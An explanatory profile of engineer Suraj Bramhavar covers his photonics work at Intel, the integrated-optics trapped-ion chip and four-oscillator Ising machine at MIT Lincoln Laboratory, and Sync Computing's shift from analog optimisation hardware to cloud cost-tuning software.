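# Suraj Bramhavar: from photonics and Sync Computing to ARIA

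## Who is Suraj Bramhavar, and what did he do in photonics?

Suraj Bramhavar is an electrical engineer who works on new kinds of computing hardware. He leads Scaling Compute, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds research. The programme aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. Before ARIA, he was co-founder and chief technology officer of Sync Computing, a company that helps customers use cloud computers more cheaply. Earlier, he worked at the chipmaker Intel and at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Lexington, Massachusetts, mostly on photonics, the engineering of light, for data centres and quantum computers. At Lincoln Laboratory he also helped develop an analog computer made of oscillators.

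The earliest firm date in his career is that of his doctorate. Boston University Photonics Center's *Photonics Center Annual Report 2012* (2014) lists him among the doctoral students who graduated in 2011–2012, with electrical engineering as his main subject and Anna Swan as his adviser. The list has no thesis titles, but optics is a reasonable guess because Swan taught a graduate course on optical measurement.

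His career after that is harder to date. The Org's short profile, *Suraj Bramhavar*, lists jobs at Intel and Lincoln Laboratory without dates or a clear order. *Integrated multi-wavelength control of an ion qubit* (Niffenegger, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) gives Lincoln Laboratory as his affiliation. The team first posted that paper in January 2020, and *Nature* published it the same year. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, he came to the agency from Sync Computing, and his fixed term as Programme Director is nearing its end. Neither the agency's biography nor The Org's profile mentions a first degree.

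### Silicon photonics and the Intel job

Silicon photonics means making optical components on silicon chips with methods taken from electronics manufacturing. The basic component is the waveguide, a narrow channel that confines and steers light. Its core has a higher refractive index than the material around it, meaning light travels more slowly in the core, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back inside. Waveguides can bend and run underneath other parts of a chip, so designers can route light much as they route current through wires.

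Most of the demand comes from communications. SPIE's *Silicon photonics shines* (2022) reported a talk in which Haisheng Rong, a senior principal scientist at Intel, called communications the technology's most important application. Servers compute with electrical signals, but optical fibre carries data further and is immune to electromagnetic interference. Each end of a fibre link therefore needs a transceiver, a module that converts electrical signals to light and back.

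In the chipset that Intel sells for these modules, a driver circuit takes in the electrical data and controls a transmitter chip, which imprints the data on laser light. At the far end of the fibre, a receiver chip turns the light into a weak current, and an amplifier strengthens the current enough for ordinary electronics to read. A fifth chip manages the module's power.

Older transceivers did the same job with separate parts. Manufacturers had to assemble the transmitter and receiver carefully and seal them hermetically, which made the modules expensive and slow to produce, according to VentureBeat's *Intel advances in silicon photonics can break the I/O power wall*. Silicon photonics moves many of those parts onto chips made on the same production lines as processors. Intel also builds the lasers into the chip, so it can test them while they are still on the wafer, the silicon disc that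 chips are cut from. Intel says in *Silicon photonics* that it has shipped more than 8 million photonic chips, with over 32 million lasers on them.

The only evidence for Bramhavar's part in this business is one line from The Org, which describes him as a photonics researcher at Intel who contributed to commercialising silicon photonics transceivers for data centres. It names no product, patent or paper, so it gives no way to judge how large his contribution was. Intel's shipment figures are little help because they cover the whole business.

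### Why a single ion needs six colours of light

His work at Lincoln Laboratory is much better documented. It applied waveguides, which are used in data centres, to the quantum computing problem of bringing many laser beams to one atom.

A trapped-ion qubit stores quantum information in a single charged atom, which electric fields suspend in a vacuum and lasers control. The atom responds strongly only to light whose wavelength matches a jump between two of its energy levels. Different tasks use different jumps, so they need different wavelengths. Niffenegger and colleagues used strontium-88 ions, which need six wavelengths.

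| Wavelength | What the light does | Path on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 461 nm (blue) | Excites a neutral strontium atom, the first step in ionising it | Its own |
| 405 nm (violet) | Frees an electron from the excited atom, leaving an ion | Shared with 422 nm |
| 422 nm (violet) | Cools the ion and makes it glow for readout | Shared with 405 nm |
| 1092 nm (infrared) | Brings the ion back when it drops out of the cooling cycle | Shared with 1033 nm |
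| 674 nm (red) | Moves the qubit between its two states | Its own |
| 1033 nm (infrared) | Empties the upper qubit state during preparation and fine cooling | Shared with 1092 nm |

To read the qubit, a detector counts photons for a few milliseconds while 422 nm light shines on the ion. The ion scatters photons only if it is in the lower state, so the count indicates which state it is in.

Most laboratories send all of this light through open space, using mirrors and lenses on a table. Those parts drift and vibrate, so the beams wander off the ion, which changes the intensity it receives and disrupts the operation. Wider beams don't need to be aimed as precisely, but they spread the power over a larger area. To compensate, the experimenter must tune the laser closer to the ion's resonance, where the ion is more likely to absorb a photon and re-emit it at random, which also causes errors.

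Adding ions makes it harder to deliver the light, since each site needs its own set of well-aimed beams and the trap's electrodes can block them. In *A broadband, individually addressable 2D-3D photonic integrated circuit for trapped-ion qubit control*, Zhi, Klawson and colleagues (2026) estimate that trapped-ion machines have reached about 100 physical qubits. They expect table-top optics to scale badly beyond that in size, alignment and sensitivity to vibration.

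### The Lincoln Laboratory chip, and his part in it

To address this, the Lincoln team put the last stretch of the optics inside the trap. An earlier chip had already delivered light to an ion through a single waveguide, but a free-space beam fed that chip. The new chip had a path for every colour in the table, and optical fibres fed it directly.

The paper has 13 authors. According to its contributions note, Bramhavar and Cheryl Sorace-Agaskar designed the integrated optical components, which carry the light. The note does not separate their contributions to the design, so Bramhavar is best credited as co-designer. J. M. Sage and John Chiaverini conceived of the work, D. Kharas oversaw fabrication, and Robert Niffenegger ran the experiments with help from seven others and analysed the data. All 13 discussed the results and contributed to the writing.

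Four fibres enter a cryogenic vacuum chamber and end in a glass block, which the team glued to the polished edge of a chip one centimetre square. Light forms a much wider spot in a fibre than in a waveguide, so each waveguide begins with a narrow tip. The tip confines the light less tightly, which widens the spot to match the fibre better.

The light then travels through a strip of silicon nitride 100 nanometres thick, surrounded by silicon dioxide glass. The strip's width ranges from 250 nanometres for violet light to 1.1 micrometres for infrared, so that its intended wavelength can travel in only one pattern. The strips run beneath the metal electrodes that hold the ion in place.

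Near the centre of the chip, each waveguide widens to up to 18 micrometres and meets a grating, a row of shallow grooves in the silicon nitride. The grooves scatter the light upwards at an angle that depends on the wavelength, the groove spacing and the refractive index. They curve slightly, which focuses the beam in one horizontal direction. The light passes through a 20-micrometre-wide square window in the electrode and reaches the ion 55 micrometres above the surface. Two colours that share a grating leave it at slightly different angles, but the beams are broad enough in the other horizontal direction for both to hit the ion.

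Several of these choices were compromises. Gratings that send light forwards at a low angle let the designers route the waveguides without crossing them, but such gratings can also send stray beams elsewhere above the chip. The designers suppressed the stray light by etching the grooves only partway through, which made the gratings less efficient.

The designers had calculated the gratings for one form of silicon nitride. Before fabrication, the laboratory developed another form that absorbed less violet and blue light and could be deposited at temperatures safe for the metal already on the wafer. The team used the new material but kept the original grating design. Because the new material had a different refractive index, the beams came out at the wrong angles and crossed 65 micrometres above the chip. This was 10 micrometres above the ion, which could not be raised to that height.

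### What the experiments showed

Niffenegger and colleagues therefore never used all six colours from the chip at once. They moved the ion sideways into the beams each operation needed, using at most three integrated beams at a time. The claim of full integration means only that each colour from the chip worked in some experiment.

The team reported loading ions with either blue or violet light from the chip, but not with both colours from the chip at once. With blue light from the chip and violet light from a free-space beam, the trap caught an ion within a few seconds. With the two sources swapped, it took about a minute because the integrated violet beam was weaker.

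Red light from the chip flipped the qubit in 6.5 microseconds. Light from the chip also prepared the qubit's starting state and cooled the ion's motion along the trap to an average of less than one quantum, the smallest unit of vibration. For readout, violet and infrared light from the chip gave an expected accuracy of 99.0% in 5 milliseconds. The team calculated this figure by measuring the bright ion and the background and estimating how often the two would be confused, allowing for decay of the upper state. Replacing the chip's infrared light with a free-space beam raised the expected accuracy to 99.6% in 3 milliseconds.

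The most persuasive result concerns vibration. If the optics sit on the same chip as the trap, the ion and the beam should shake together, so vibration should have little effect on the ion. To test this, the team clamped the vibrating head of the cryogenic cooler to the trap mount, more firmly each time, and measured how long the qubit stayed coherent, keeping the phase relation between its two states. They applied two laser pulses with a delay between them. Any disturbance of the phase during the delay weakens the measured signal.

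With the cooler isolated, coherence lasted about 600 microseconds whether the red light came through free space or through the chip. As the shaking increased, the coherence time fell rapidly with the free-space beam but did not change with the integrated one. The team concluded from the uncertainty in the data that the chip reduced the effect of acceleration by a factor of at least 25. This is most relevant to portable clocks and sensors, which have to work outside a quiet laboratory.

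The red path lost 31.4 decibels in total. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power, so only about one part in 1,400 of the light arrived. Getting the light from the fibre into the chip accounted for 10 decibels of the loss, the grating for 11, and the waveguide itself for only 0.4. Another 7 came from the fibres shifting out of line when the assembly cooled to 7 kelvin, and 3 from the fibre connections into the vacuum chamber. Total losses at other wavelengths were 35 decibels at 422 nm, 31.5 at 461 nm and an estimated 26.4 at 1092 nm.

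This loss of light was acceptable for one ion because the chip's beams were so small. A typical free-space beam has more than 100 times the cross-section, so most of its light misses the ion, and the two methods gave comparable effects for similar laser power. But a processor with thousands of sites would waste light at every one, and the team expected better materials, packaging and gratings to reduce the loss.

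Heating was another weakness. The ion gained about 640 quanta of motion per second, compared with roughly 10 in the laboratory's simpler traps of similar design, and the team had not found the cause. The heating would matter for a quantum computer because two-qubit gates usually work through the shared motion of ions. The paper reports no two-qubit gate.

### Trapped-ion chips since then

Later groups have gone further than Lincoln in some ways and less far in others. In *Multi-zone trapped-ion qubit control in an integrated photonics QCCD device* (2024), Mordini, Ricci Vasquez and colleagues at ETH Zürich moved a calcium ion between two zones of a chip in 200 microseconds and controlled the qubit with integrated light in both. A large processor would probably move ions this way. About 70% of the light from the fibres entered their chip, compared with a tenth for red light at Lincoln. But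 their waveguides carried only red and infrared light, while the blue and ultraviolet beams still crossed free space, so the Lincoln chip integrated more colours.

Zhi and colleagues, at the University of California's Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses, want to replace the grating. A grating bends each colour differently, so a chip that needs tight focusing at many wavelengths needs many gratings, which take up room around the ion. Their chip uses a flat lens in the waveguide layer and a tiny 3D-printed mirror, which together focus light from 405 to 880 nm onto three spots 5 micrometres apart. The lens and mirror lose only about 2 decibels. The total loss from fibre to ion is about 10 decibels in the near infrared but 35 at 405 nm, mostly because of the waveguide material. With calcium ions, the team showed that infrared light from the chip acts mainly on one ion of a neighbouring pair, which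 is well short of running a qubit on integrated light alone.

Both newer chips have trouble with electric charge. Light leaves through a gap in the metal, and the insulating material there can collect electrons and distort the field that holds the ion. The Lincoln team covered these gaps with a thin, transparent conducting film and noticed no such charging from its integrated beams, though it listed the film among the possible causes of the heating. The Zürich group used the ion to map the distortion and corrected the electrode voltages to cancel it. In the Californian chip, charging still prevents a full demonstration.

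## What was the analog computer he helped to develop at MIT Lincoln Laboratory?

Bramhavar's other documented project at Lincoln Laboratory was an analog computer, a machine that computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages or phases, instead of 1s and 0s. It consisted of four electronic oscillators on a breadboard, a plastic board for trying out circuits. The parts cost about $20, according to MIT News' *Nature can help solve optimization problems*.

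*Analog Coupled Oscillator Based Weighted Ising Machine* (Chou, Bramhavar and colleagues, 2019) describes the machine and lists what each of its four authors did. The paper marks Jeffrey Chou and Bramhavar as equal contributors, but Chou conceived, built and tested the circuit, with Siddhartha Ghosh helping to build it. Bramhavar calculated how larger versions would perform, and he and Chou wrote the text. William Herzog advised.

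### MAX-CUT and the Ising energy

The machine was meant for combinatorial optimisation, which means finding the best of many possible combinations when there can be too many to check one by one. The usual example is finding the shortest route for a salesperson visiting a set of cities. Comparing every route is easy with five cities, but each extra city multiplies the number of routes. Scheduling shifts and planning shipments involve the same difficulty.

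Chou and Bramhavar's team tested the machine on a simpler problem, MAX-CUT. Given a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If the edges have different weights, the aim is to maximise the total weight of the edges that cross. Four nodes can be divided in eight ways, counting the one that leaves all four together, while 300 nodes can be divided in about 10⁹⁰ ways.

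The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, turns this into a question about energy. Each node gets a spin *s*, which is +1 if the node is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. Each pair of nodes gets a coupling *J*. The energy is

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum here counts each pair once. (The full formula has a second term that biases single spins, but MAX-CUT doesn't need it.) If *J* is negative, two equal spins raise the energy and two opposite spins lower it. So if *J* is minus the weight of the edge, the arrangement with the lowest energy is also the one with the largest cut. This arrangement is the ground state, and an Ising machine is a device whose physical state settles towards it.

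Take four nodes with an edge between every pair, which makes six edges, and set *J* = −1 for each.

| Division of the nodes | Ways to assign the spins | Edges cut | Energy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 and 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

In a 2–2 division, the four pairs with opposite spins contribute −1 each and the two pairs with equal spins +1 each, for a total of −2. No division can cut all six edges, because any three nodes must include two in the same group. Physicists call this frustration, and it accounts for much of the difficulty of large problems.

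The paper has a sign error in this example. Chou and colleagues print the energy with the minus sign, as above, but set *J* = 1. With that value, equal spins would have the lowest energy, and the ground state would put all four nodes in one group. The six solutions they list are the 2–2 divisions, which need *J* = −1. *Experiments with an oscillator based Ising machine* (Roy and Ulmann, 2025) uses the same formula and states the rule correctly, with *J* equal to minus the edge weight. The error doesn't affect the measurements, because the circuit could apply couplings of either sign and its oscillators did settle into opposite pairs.

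### How oscillators can stand for spins

The idea of using ordinary oscillators as spins came from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Oscillator-based Ising Machine*, Wang and Roychowdhury (2017) argued that almost any self-sustaining oscillator would work. Each oscillator stores its spin in its phase, which is how far it is through its cycle compared with a reference. An oscillator in step with the reference has a phase of 0° and represents +1, while one half a cycle out of step has a phase of 180° and represents −1.

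The cosine of the difference between two phases is +1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite, exactly like the product of two spins. The Ising energy can therefore be rewritten for phases θ:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Coupled oscillators lower this energy by themselves. Each one slightly shifts the timing of the others, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665 when two pendulum clocks on the same surface came to swing in opposite directions. In the standard simplified model, the phase of oscillator *i* changes at the rate −Σ Jᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), summed over the other oscillators, which is the negative of the energy's slope with respect to that phase. Each phase therefore shifts in the direction that lowers the energy, and without noise the total energy can't rise. When *J* is negative, the phases of two oscillators move away from each other until they differ by half a cycle.

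But phases can take any value, so the lowest-energy state may not be a valid answer. For example, three oscillators that all push each other away can settle 120° apart, with an energy of −1.5, while the best arrangement of actual spins has an energy of −1. To prevent this, Wang and Roychowdhury fed every oscillator an extra signal at twice its own frequency. That signal repeats every half cycle of the oscillator, so it affects an oscillator at 0° and one at 180° in the same way, and it holds each phase at one of those two values.

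The strength of the extra signal is hard to choose. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) works through a small frustrated network in which no valid arrangement of spins is stable when the signal is weak, and every arrangement is stable when it is strong. No setting makes the best arrangements the only stable ones. A designer can increase the signal gradually so that the phases settle into a good arrangement before it locks them in, but in general this does not guarantee reaching the ground state.

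### The four-oscillator circuit

The Lincoln machine was not the first or largest of its kind. Wang, Wu and Roychowdhury (2019), in *New Computational Results and Hardware Prototypes for Oscillator-based Ising Machines*, had already built versions at Berkeley with 8, 32, 64 and 240 oscillators. The largest ran on about 5 watts and reached the best known energy on random test problems, but it had couplings for only 1,200 of its 28,680 pairs of oscillators. In the Lincoln machine, Chou and colleagues connected every pair and could set each coupling to one of many strengths. They believed it was the first all-electronic oscillator machine with multi-bit weights. They also tested it on far more problems than the 20 they found reported for the Berkeley machine.

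Each oscillator was a loop of inductors and capacitors in which energy passed back and forth 50,000 times a second. Transistors replaced the energy lost. A crossbar connected the oscillators in a grid where each one's output met the inputs of the others. At each crossing, a digitally controlled resistor set how strongly one oscillator affected another. An amplifier added these contributions and fed the sum into the receiving oscillator. The Berkeley machines had resistors directly between oscillators, so each new connection added to the electrical load on the oscillators. The crossbar could avoid this with a simple buffer circuit.

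For each problem, a small microcontroller set the six weights one after another. A computer then compared each oscillator's phase with that of the first, and assigned the oscillator to the other group if the difference was more than 90°. This rounding replaced the double-frequency signal. The team also found that four oscillators needed no gradual ramping, though their simulations indicated that larger networks would.

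### What the team measured

After the last weight changed, the phases settled in about 100 microseconds, or five cycles. With larger capacitors, which slowed the oscillators to 5 kHz, settling took about ten times as long. This supports the team's view that faster oscillators would give faster answers. The 100 microseconds doesn't include the time to load the weights, though, and the oscillators were already running with five of the six weights set.

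The main test used more than 2,000 random problems, with ten trials of each. The circuit reached the ground state in 98% of runs with binary weights, where an edge is either present or absent, and in 84% with 5-bit weights, which allow much finer differences between edges. MIT News reported only the 98% figure.

A random guess has a 3 in 8 chance of being right on the fully connected example above, and a 1 in 8 chance when only one division is best. The circuit did much better than chance. But any digital computer can check all eight divisions almost instantly, so the experiment tested whether the circuit works and gave no evidence of an advantage over digital computers.

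The circuit always found the ground state when the gap between the lowest energy and the next lowest was more than 2. With smaller gaps, the success rate fell to less than 90%, because noise in the circuit made the two energies hard to tell apart. Finer weights produce smaller gaps, which explains the drop from 98% to 84%.

A machine that is sometimes wrong can simply run again, and the best of several answers is easy to pick out. If each run fails with probability 0.16, then *n* independent runs all fail with probability 0.16ⁿ. For 99% confidence this has to be 0.01, so

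n = log(0.01) / log(0.16) ≈ 2.5

At five cycles per run, that is about 13 cycles, the figure Chou and colleagues give. In practice, the circuit would need three whole runs, or 15 cycles. The calculation also slightly underestimates the cycles needed for hard problems, because the 84% success rate is an average over easy and hard ones. For a problem the circuit solves only half the time, the same formula gives about 33 cycles.

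### The case for larger machines

All of the paper's claims about competing with other computers come from Bramhavar's simulations. He solved the equations for the phases numerically, with added noise, and counted how often the simulated machine reached the ground state. On four nodes, the simulation matched the measured success rates reasonably well.

For larger sizes he first used Möbius ladders, graphs in which the nodes form a ring and each node also has an edge to the one opposite. The success rate fell from nearly 100% with 8 nodes to about 3% with 300. At 3%, it takes about 150 runs to be 99% sure of finding the best answer. Since each run is short, the predicted total time still compared well with published results from an optical Ising machine on the same graphs. The team added that runs that miss the best answer often end close to it, which is good enough for many purposes.

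Möbius ladders are a weak test, however. *Complexity continuum within Ising formulation of NP problems* (2020) showed that an ordinary algorithm can solve them in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. That is slow growth for this field, so the machine's doing well on them is little evidence that it can solve hard problems. The fall to 3% may also overstate the machine's weakness, because the team chose a short ramp of the double-frequency signal to keep the forecast pessimistic.

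In the second, harder test, Bramhavar generated 100 random graphs at each size, with three edges per node, and compared the simulated machine with an algorithm running on a graphics processor. The oscillators outperformed the algorithm above roughly 150 nodes. But this result assumed oscillators running at 1 MHz, 20 times faster than the real ones, and counted only the time they spent oscillating. The graphs were also sparse, although the machine's selling point was that it could connect every oscillator to every other. The paper left denser problems for later work.

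Wiring was the other obstacle, because the number of couplings needed to connect every pair of oscillators grows with the square of the number of oscillators. Four oscillators need six couplings, while 1,000 need 499,500. The paper called dense connections among more than 1,000 oscillators a major challenge and suggested that many signals might share the same wires. Chou was more confident, telling MIT News that the team had an architecture that could fully connect thousands. Bramhavar told the same outlet that a machine with 500 nodes might start to compete with existing computers, and one with 1,000 might beat them.

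### Oscillator machines in 2025 and 2026

Connecting every oscillator to every other one has remained difficult. Engineers have put more than 1,000 oscillators on a single chip, but only by linking each one to a small number of others. A dense problem doesn't fit such a chip directly, and working out how to map it onto the chip can itself be a hard optimisation problem.

Chips that connect every pair of spins are much smaller. University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* describes one with 59 spins. It used up to 100 times less energy per solution than software, and up to 100,000 times less than a quantum annealer, a cryogenically cooled quantum machine for the same kind of problem. This is much better evidence than the Lincoln team had, because it comes from a working chip. Still, 59 is about an eighth of the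 500 nodes at which Bramhavar expected such machines to become competitive. The Minnesota team now wants to combine several chips, but has not decided how to divide a problem among them.

Smaller chips already face that problem. *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* (2026) uses a 45-spin chip that draws 24 milliwatts, and has to break larger problems into pieces and solve them repeatedly. Getting data in and out takes time too. The 46-spin card in *Influence maximization under the linear threshold model on a CMOS Ising solver* takes 164 microseconds for the Ising computation, but about 400 including the surrounding software.

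Some groups are changing the hardware. In May 2026 KAIST, a South Korean university, announced a machine in which each oscillator and each coupler is a single silicon transistor. This design is meant to reduce the small frequency differences that upset synchronisation. The machine solved MAX-CUT problems, but the announcement gives no sizes or speeds.

Another approach drops the analog parts and uses a digital chip to calculate the oscillators' equations. *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a 400-node design that would take 5 microseconds per run, according to simulations of the finished layout. Its cuts averaged 98.4% of the best possible size, but only 8 of its 100 runs found the best cut. Lincoln's four-oscillator circuit found the best cut in 98% of runs, though on far smaller problems.

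Optimisation is still the main use for all these machines, but *Coupled Dynamical System for Sparsemax Attention* (Sun and Huang, 2026) simulates a variant that performs one of the operations inside AI language models.

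## How did Sync Computing move from analog hardware to cloud software?

Sync Computing was founded to build oscillator computers. By the end of 2021, its product was software that works out which cloud machines a customer should rent. Chou, who became chief executive, says the company changed mainly because it was hard to find customers for the original idea.

### Leaving Lincoln Laboratory

The inventions came before the company. In January 2019, Chou, Bramhavar, Herzog and Ghosh filed an invention disclosure, a form employees use to report an invention to their employer. The disclosure concerned oscillators linked by light travelling through open space, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Sync Computing*. A provisional patent application, which reserves an early filing date for a later full application, followed in March.

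Optical links were a way around the wiring problem. *All-to-all connected oscillator networks for solving combinatorial optimization problems* (2023), a patent on the same four-oscillator computer, describes the scheme. Each oscillator drives its own light source and sends its signal at its own frequency. A reflector scatters all the light over all the detectors, so every oscillator receives every signal without a wire. Circuits at the receiving end separate the signals by frequency, weight each one and add them up. Each pair of oscillators still needs its own weight.

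In October 2019, just before leaving the laboratory, Chou and Bramhavar filed a second disclosure, for an all-electrical version. Another provisional application soon followed, and MIT filed a full one under the same title in August 2020. The resulting patent, *All electrical fully connected coupled oscillator Ising machine* (Chou, Bramhavar and colleagues, 2023), goes beyond optimisation to describe oscillator networks that decode signals, and others that run logic gates backwards and could factor numbers. MIT owns the patent, and the founders created Sync Computing to license the laboratory's inventions.

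Sync and the laboratory signed a nondisclosure agreement in November 2019, immediately after the company was formed. That month they also agreed that Sync would provide engineering services, and the founders then debugged the laboratory's circuit board and refined its prototype. Underscore VC and The Engine, a venture capital firm that MIT created for technologies that take a long time to reach the market, provided early funding.

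In 2020 the Federal Laboratory Consortium, a network of US government laboratories, gave the project a regional award for technology transfer. The consortium then expected Bramhavar to begin a fellowship in autumn 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, sponsored the fellowship, and a nonprofit called Activate managed it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory and Activate welcome entrepreneurial research fellows* names him as one of five fellows chosen from more than 120 company applications. He returned to Lincoln for two years as a founder developing his company's technology.

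### The first plan: an Optimization Processing Unit

Sync Computing planned to build an Optimization Processing Unit (OPU), a chip that would accelerate combinatorial optimisation, roughly as a graphics processor accelerates image processing. Its developers described it as an algorithm in hardware form.

The OPU had many possible markets. Activate's *Sync Computing* mentions telecoms, pharmaceuticals, finance, logistics and machine learning. The Federal Laboratory Consortium added materials simulation and satellite scheduling, and noted that the team was still assessing where the OPU would be most useful. All of these fields contain hard optimisation problems, but the founders had a four-oscillator prototype and no particular buyer, and such a long list gave them little help in deciding what to build first.

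### Why the company turned to software

The fullest account of the change is Chou's, in Alation's podcast *Declarative Computing in an AI World*. The host, Satyen Sangani, had invested in Sync, but Chou's account is not especially flattering to the company. He said the founders had a hammer and were looking for a nail. Apart from perhaps a couple of finance firms, they could not find businesses whose main problem was unsolved math. Most companies were more worried about finding customers.

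So they looked for a problem first, and chose one they knew from high-performance computing, the use of large clusters for scientific work. Before running a simulation, a researcher has to request a number of machines. Chou recalled asking for 2,000 because that was the maximum and somebody else was paying. Software that could examine a job and choose the hardware would eliminate much of this waste. Choosing well is also an optimisation problem, which linked the new business to the old one.

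The company won government grants to try this on simulations for the US Air Force. Chou said that venture capitalists liked the technology when the founders showed them the results in 2020 and 2021, but wanted a bigger market. The founders then turned to commercial data processing. They chose Databricks, a company whose platform runs large data jobs, over its rival Snowflake because Databricks allowed more of the hardware settings to be adjusted.

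Bramhavar made the case for the new business in *Rising above the clouds*, which Sync Computing published on 3 January 2022. He argued that engineers put great effort into building faster computers but comparatively little into deciding which work should go on which machine. He wrote that Amazon's cloud service alone offered around 400 types of machine, and that the wrong choice could make a job five times slower or five times more expensive.

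In his essay, Bramhavar promised a scheduling engine built around a "unique processor" and able to distribute work among machines in milliseconds, and he did not say that the company had given up on special hardware. Engine Ventures' *Sync Computing* similarly says that the founders noticed that computing clusters pose the same scheduling problems as the movement of physical goods. This is compatible with Chou's account but leaves out the failed search for customers. Bramhavar's essay doesn't give his reasons for the change, so the commercial explanation depends on Chou's account.

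Sync probably moved from hardware to software gradually. IPqwery's *Sync Computing Corp*, a patent listing, shows that the company filed an international application for an OPU in July 2021, with Bramhavar as one of three inventors. The design used digital oscillators, so Sync had already moved partly away from analog circuits. The work may be older than the application, since international applications can follow the original filing by up to a year. By December 2021, Sync had published results from its cloud software. Chou later told Alation that the company no longer really used analog computing, which had become more of an inspiration, and that its algorithms were fairly traditional.

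### How the software chooses a cluster

Sync's first product was for Apache Spark, an open-source program that splits a large data job into tasks and spreads them over a cluster of rented machines. One machine, the driver, coordinates the others, called workers. The customer chooses the type and number of machines and pays for them until the job ends.

If every part of a job could be split evenly, doubling the workers would halve the time and leave the cost of the workers unchanged. Real jobs have parts that can't be split. A crude formula for the running time with *n* processors is

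T = a + b/n

where *a* is the time taken by work that cannot be shared out and *b* is the amount of work that can. If each worker processor costs *p* per minute, and the driver and other fixed items cost *d* per minute, the total is

C = (pn + d)(a + b/n)

If a job uses too many processors, the customer pays for them while most sit idle, and if it uses too few, the job runs so long that the fixed charges mount up. The cost is lowest with √(db/pa) processors.

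Sync's tool, first called Autotuner and later Gradient, used far more detail than this. It read how long each task took from the log that Spark writes during a run, and estimated how those times would change on other hardware. It then combined the estimates with current cloud prices and searched for the cheapest configuration, the fastest, or a compromise, without changing the customer's code. Bramhavar is a co-inventor on the company's 2022 patent application for this method of allocating cloud resources from log files.

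### The Duolingo test

The best-documented example is a daily data job at Duolingo, the language-learning company, that processed 2 terabytes and cost about $6 per run. Sync Computing reported that the job cost 55% less when Duolingo ran it on the recommended cluster (*How Duolingo reduced their EMR job cost by 55%*).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual processors | 1,664 | 384 |
| Running time | 17 minutes | 22 minutes |
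| Processor-minutes (processors × time) | 28,288 | 8,448 |
| Cost | 100% | 45% |

The original cluster was far too big, with only about a sixth of its processor cores active on average. Putting the two running times into the formula above gives *a* = 15.5 minutes, so only about 1.5 of the original cluster's 17 minutes went on work that more processors could have speeded up. Two measurements can't test the formula, but they show why removing three-quarters of the processors added only five minutes. By the same estimate, a cluster half the original size would have taken 18.5 minutes and used 46% fewer processor-minutes than the original, making it a better choice than the quarter-size cluster for a customer in a hurry.

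The tool also picked a smaller driver, which cut the driver cost nearly tenfold. It didn't shrink the cluster further because the job would then have run longer, raising the driver and storage charges.

A 55% saving on this job is about $3.30 per run, or $1,200 a year if it runs once a day. Duolingo's second test job cost $101 per run, so a similar percentage there would save about $55. Running time rose by 29%, which Sync's later publicity called negligible, though Duolingo had said that cost was its priority. The figures come from Sync itself. The cluster was also badly oversized, so a customer that had already tuned its jobs would have less to gain.

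### From recommendations to automatic control

The first version gave recommendations that an engineer had to apply. This doesn't work well for a company that runs a thousand jobs a day, since nobody has time to check that many recommendations. Sync opened a programming interface in August 2022 so that customers could automate the process, and later versions of Gradient could change the clusters automatically.

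Sync Computing called its approach declarative computing. Its *May 2024 Release Notes* (2024) explained that users should state the result they want, such as a one-hour running time at the lowest cost, and let the software choose the machines. Ordinary autoscaling adds machines when the current ones are busy and removes them when they are idle, which keeps machines in use but does not target a particular cost or finishing time.

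Gradient starts with the same basic model for every job. After each run, it compares the result with its prediction, updates that job's model and may try a different configuration next time. Chou said it needed about five to ten runs before it began to optimise a job. It therefore suits jobs that run hourly or daily and is little use for one-off queries.

A job might process 50 gigabytes of data one day and 800 the next, so a cluster that suited the first run could be far too small for the second. Sync added data size to its models so that the cluster could grow or shrink as needed and jobs still finished in about the same time.

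Customers were also less tolerant of mistakes than Chou had expected. He had assumed they would accept a tool that saved money on half their jobs and made no difference to the rest. But businesses depended on these production jobs, and the engineers responsible feared for their positions if something broke. Prospective customers typically tested about five jobs and lost interest if one went wrong.

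When Sync Computing (2024) announced a partnership with Databricks, it advertised savings of up to 50% on Databricks computing costs. This is the seller's maximum and doesn't show what a typical customer saved. Chou's example of a large customer that could save about $600,000 was a projection.

### Investors, and what became of the company

In January 2022 Sync Computing (2022) announced its first products and $6.1 million in funding, led by Moore Strategic Ventures and National Grid Partners. It also had a $1 million contract from the US Department of Defense to optimise large distributed workloads. Alongside Autotuner, it offered a preview of Orchestrator, meant to schedule many connected jobs together. VentureBeat's *Sync Computing looks to optimize cloud performance* wrongly described both founders as having PhDs from MIT. Bramhavar's is from Boston University and Chou's is from the University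 of California, Berkeley.

In August 2022, Sync Computing raised another $15.5 million in a round led by Costanoa Ventures (Sync Computing, 2022). SiliconANGLE's *Cloud optimization startup Sync Computing raises $15.5M* (2022) put its total funding at $22.9 million, citing the business database Crunchbase, and reported that the company had 14 staff and hoped to have 25 by the end of the year. In its January announcement, the company had described itself as harnessing the computational power of physics, but by August it had changed this to the power of mathematical optimisation.

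On 10 June 2025, the US bank Capital One (2025) announced that the Sync Computing team had joined its business that sells software to other companies. It was using Sync's product to add automatic optimisation of Databricks jobs to Slingshot, its tool for managing cloud data costs. Customers could let Slingshot change some jobs by itself and require approval for others. Capital One did not say that it had bought Sync Computing, and gave no price or terms.

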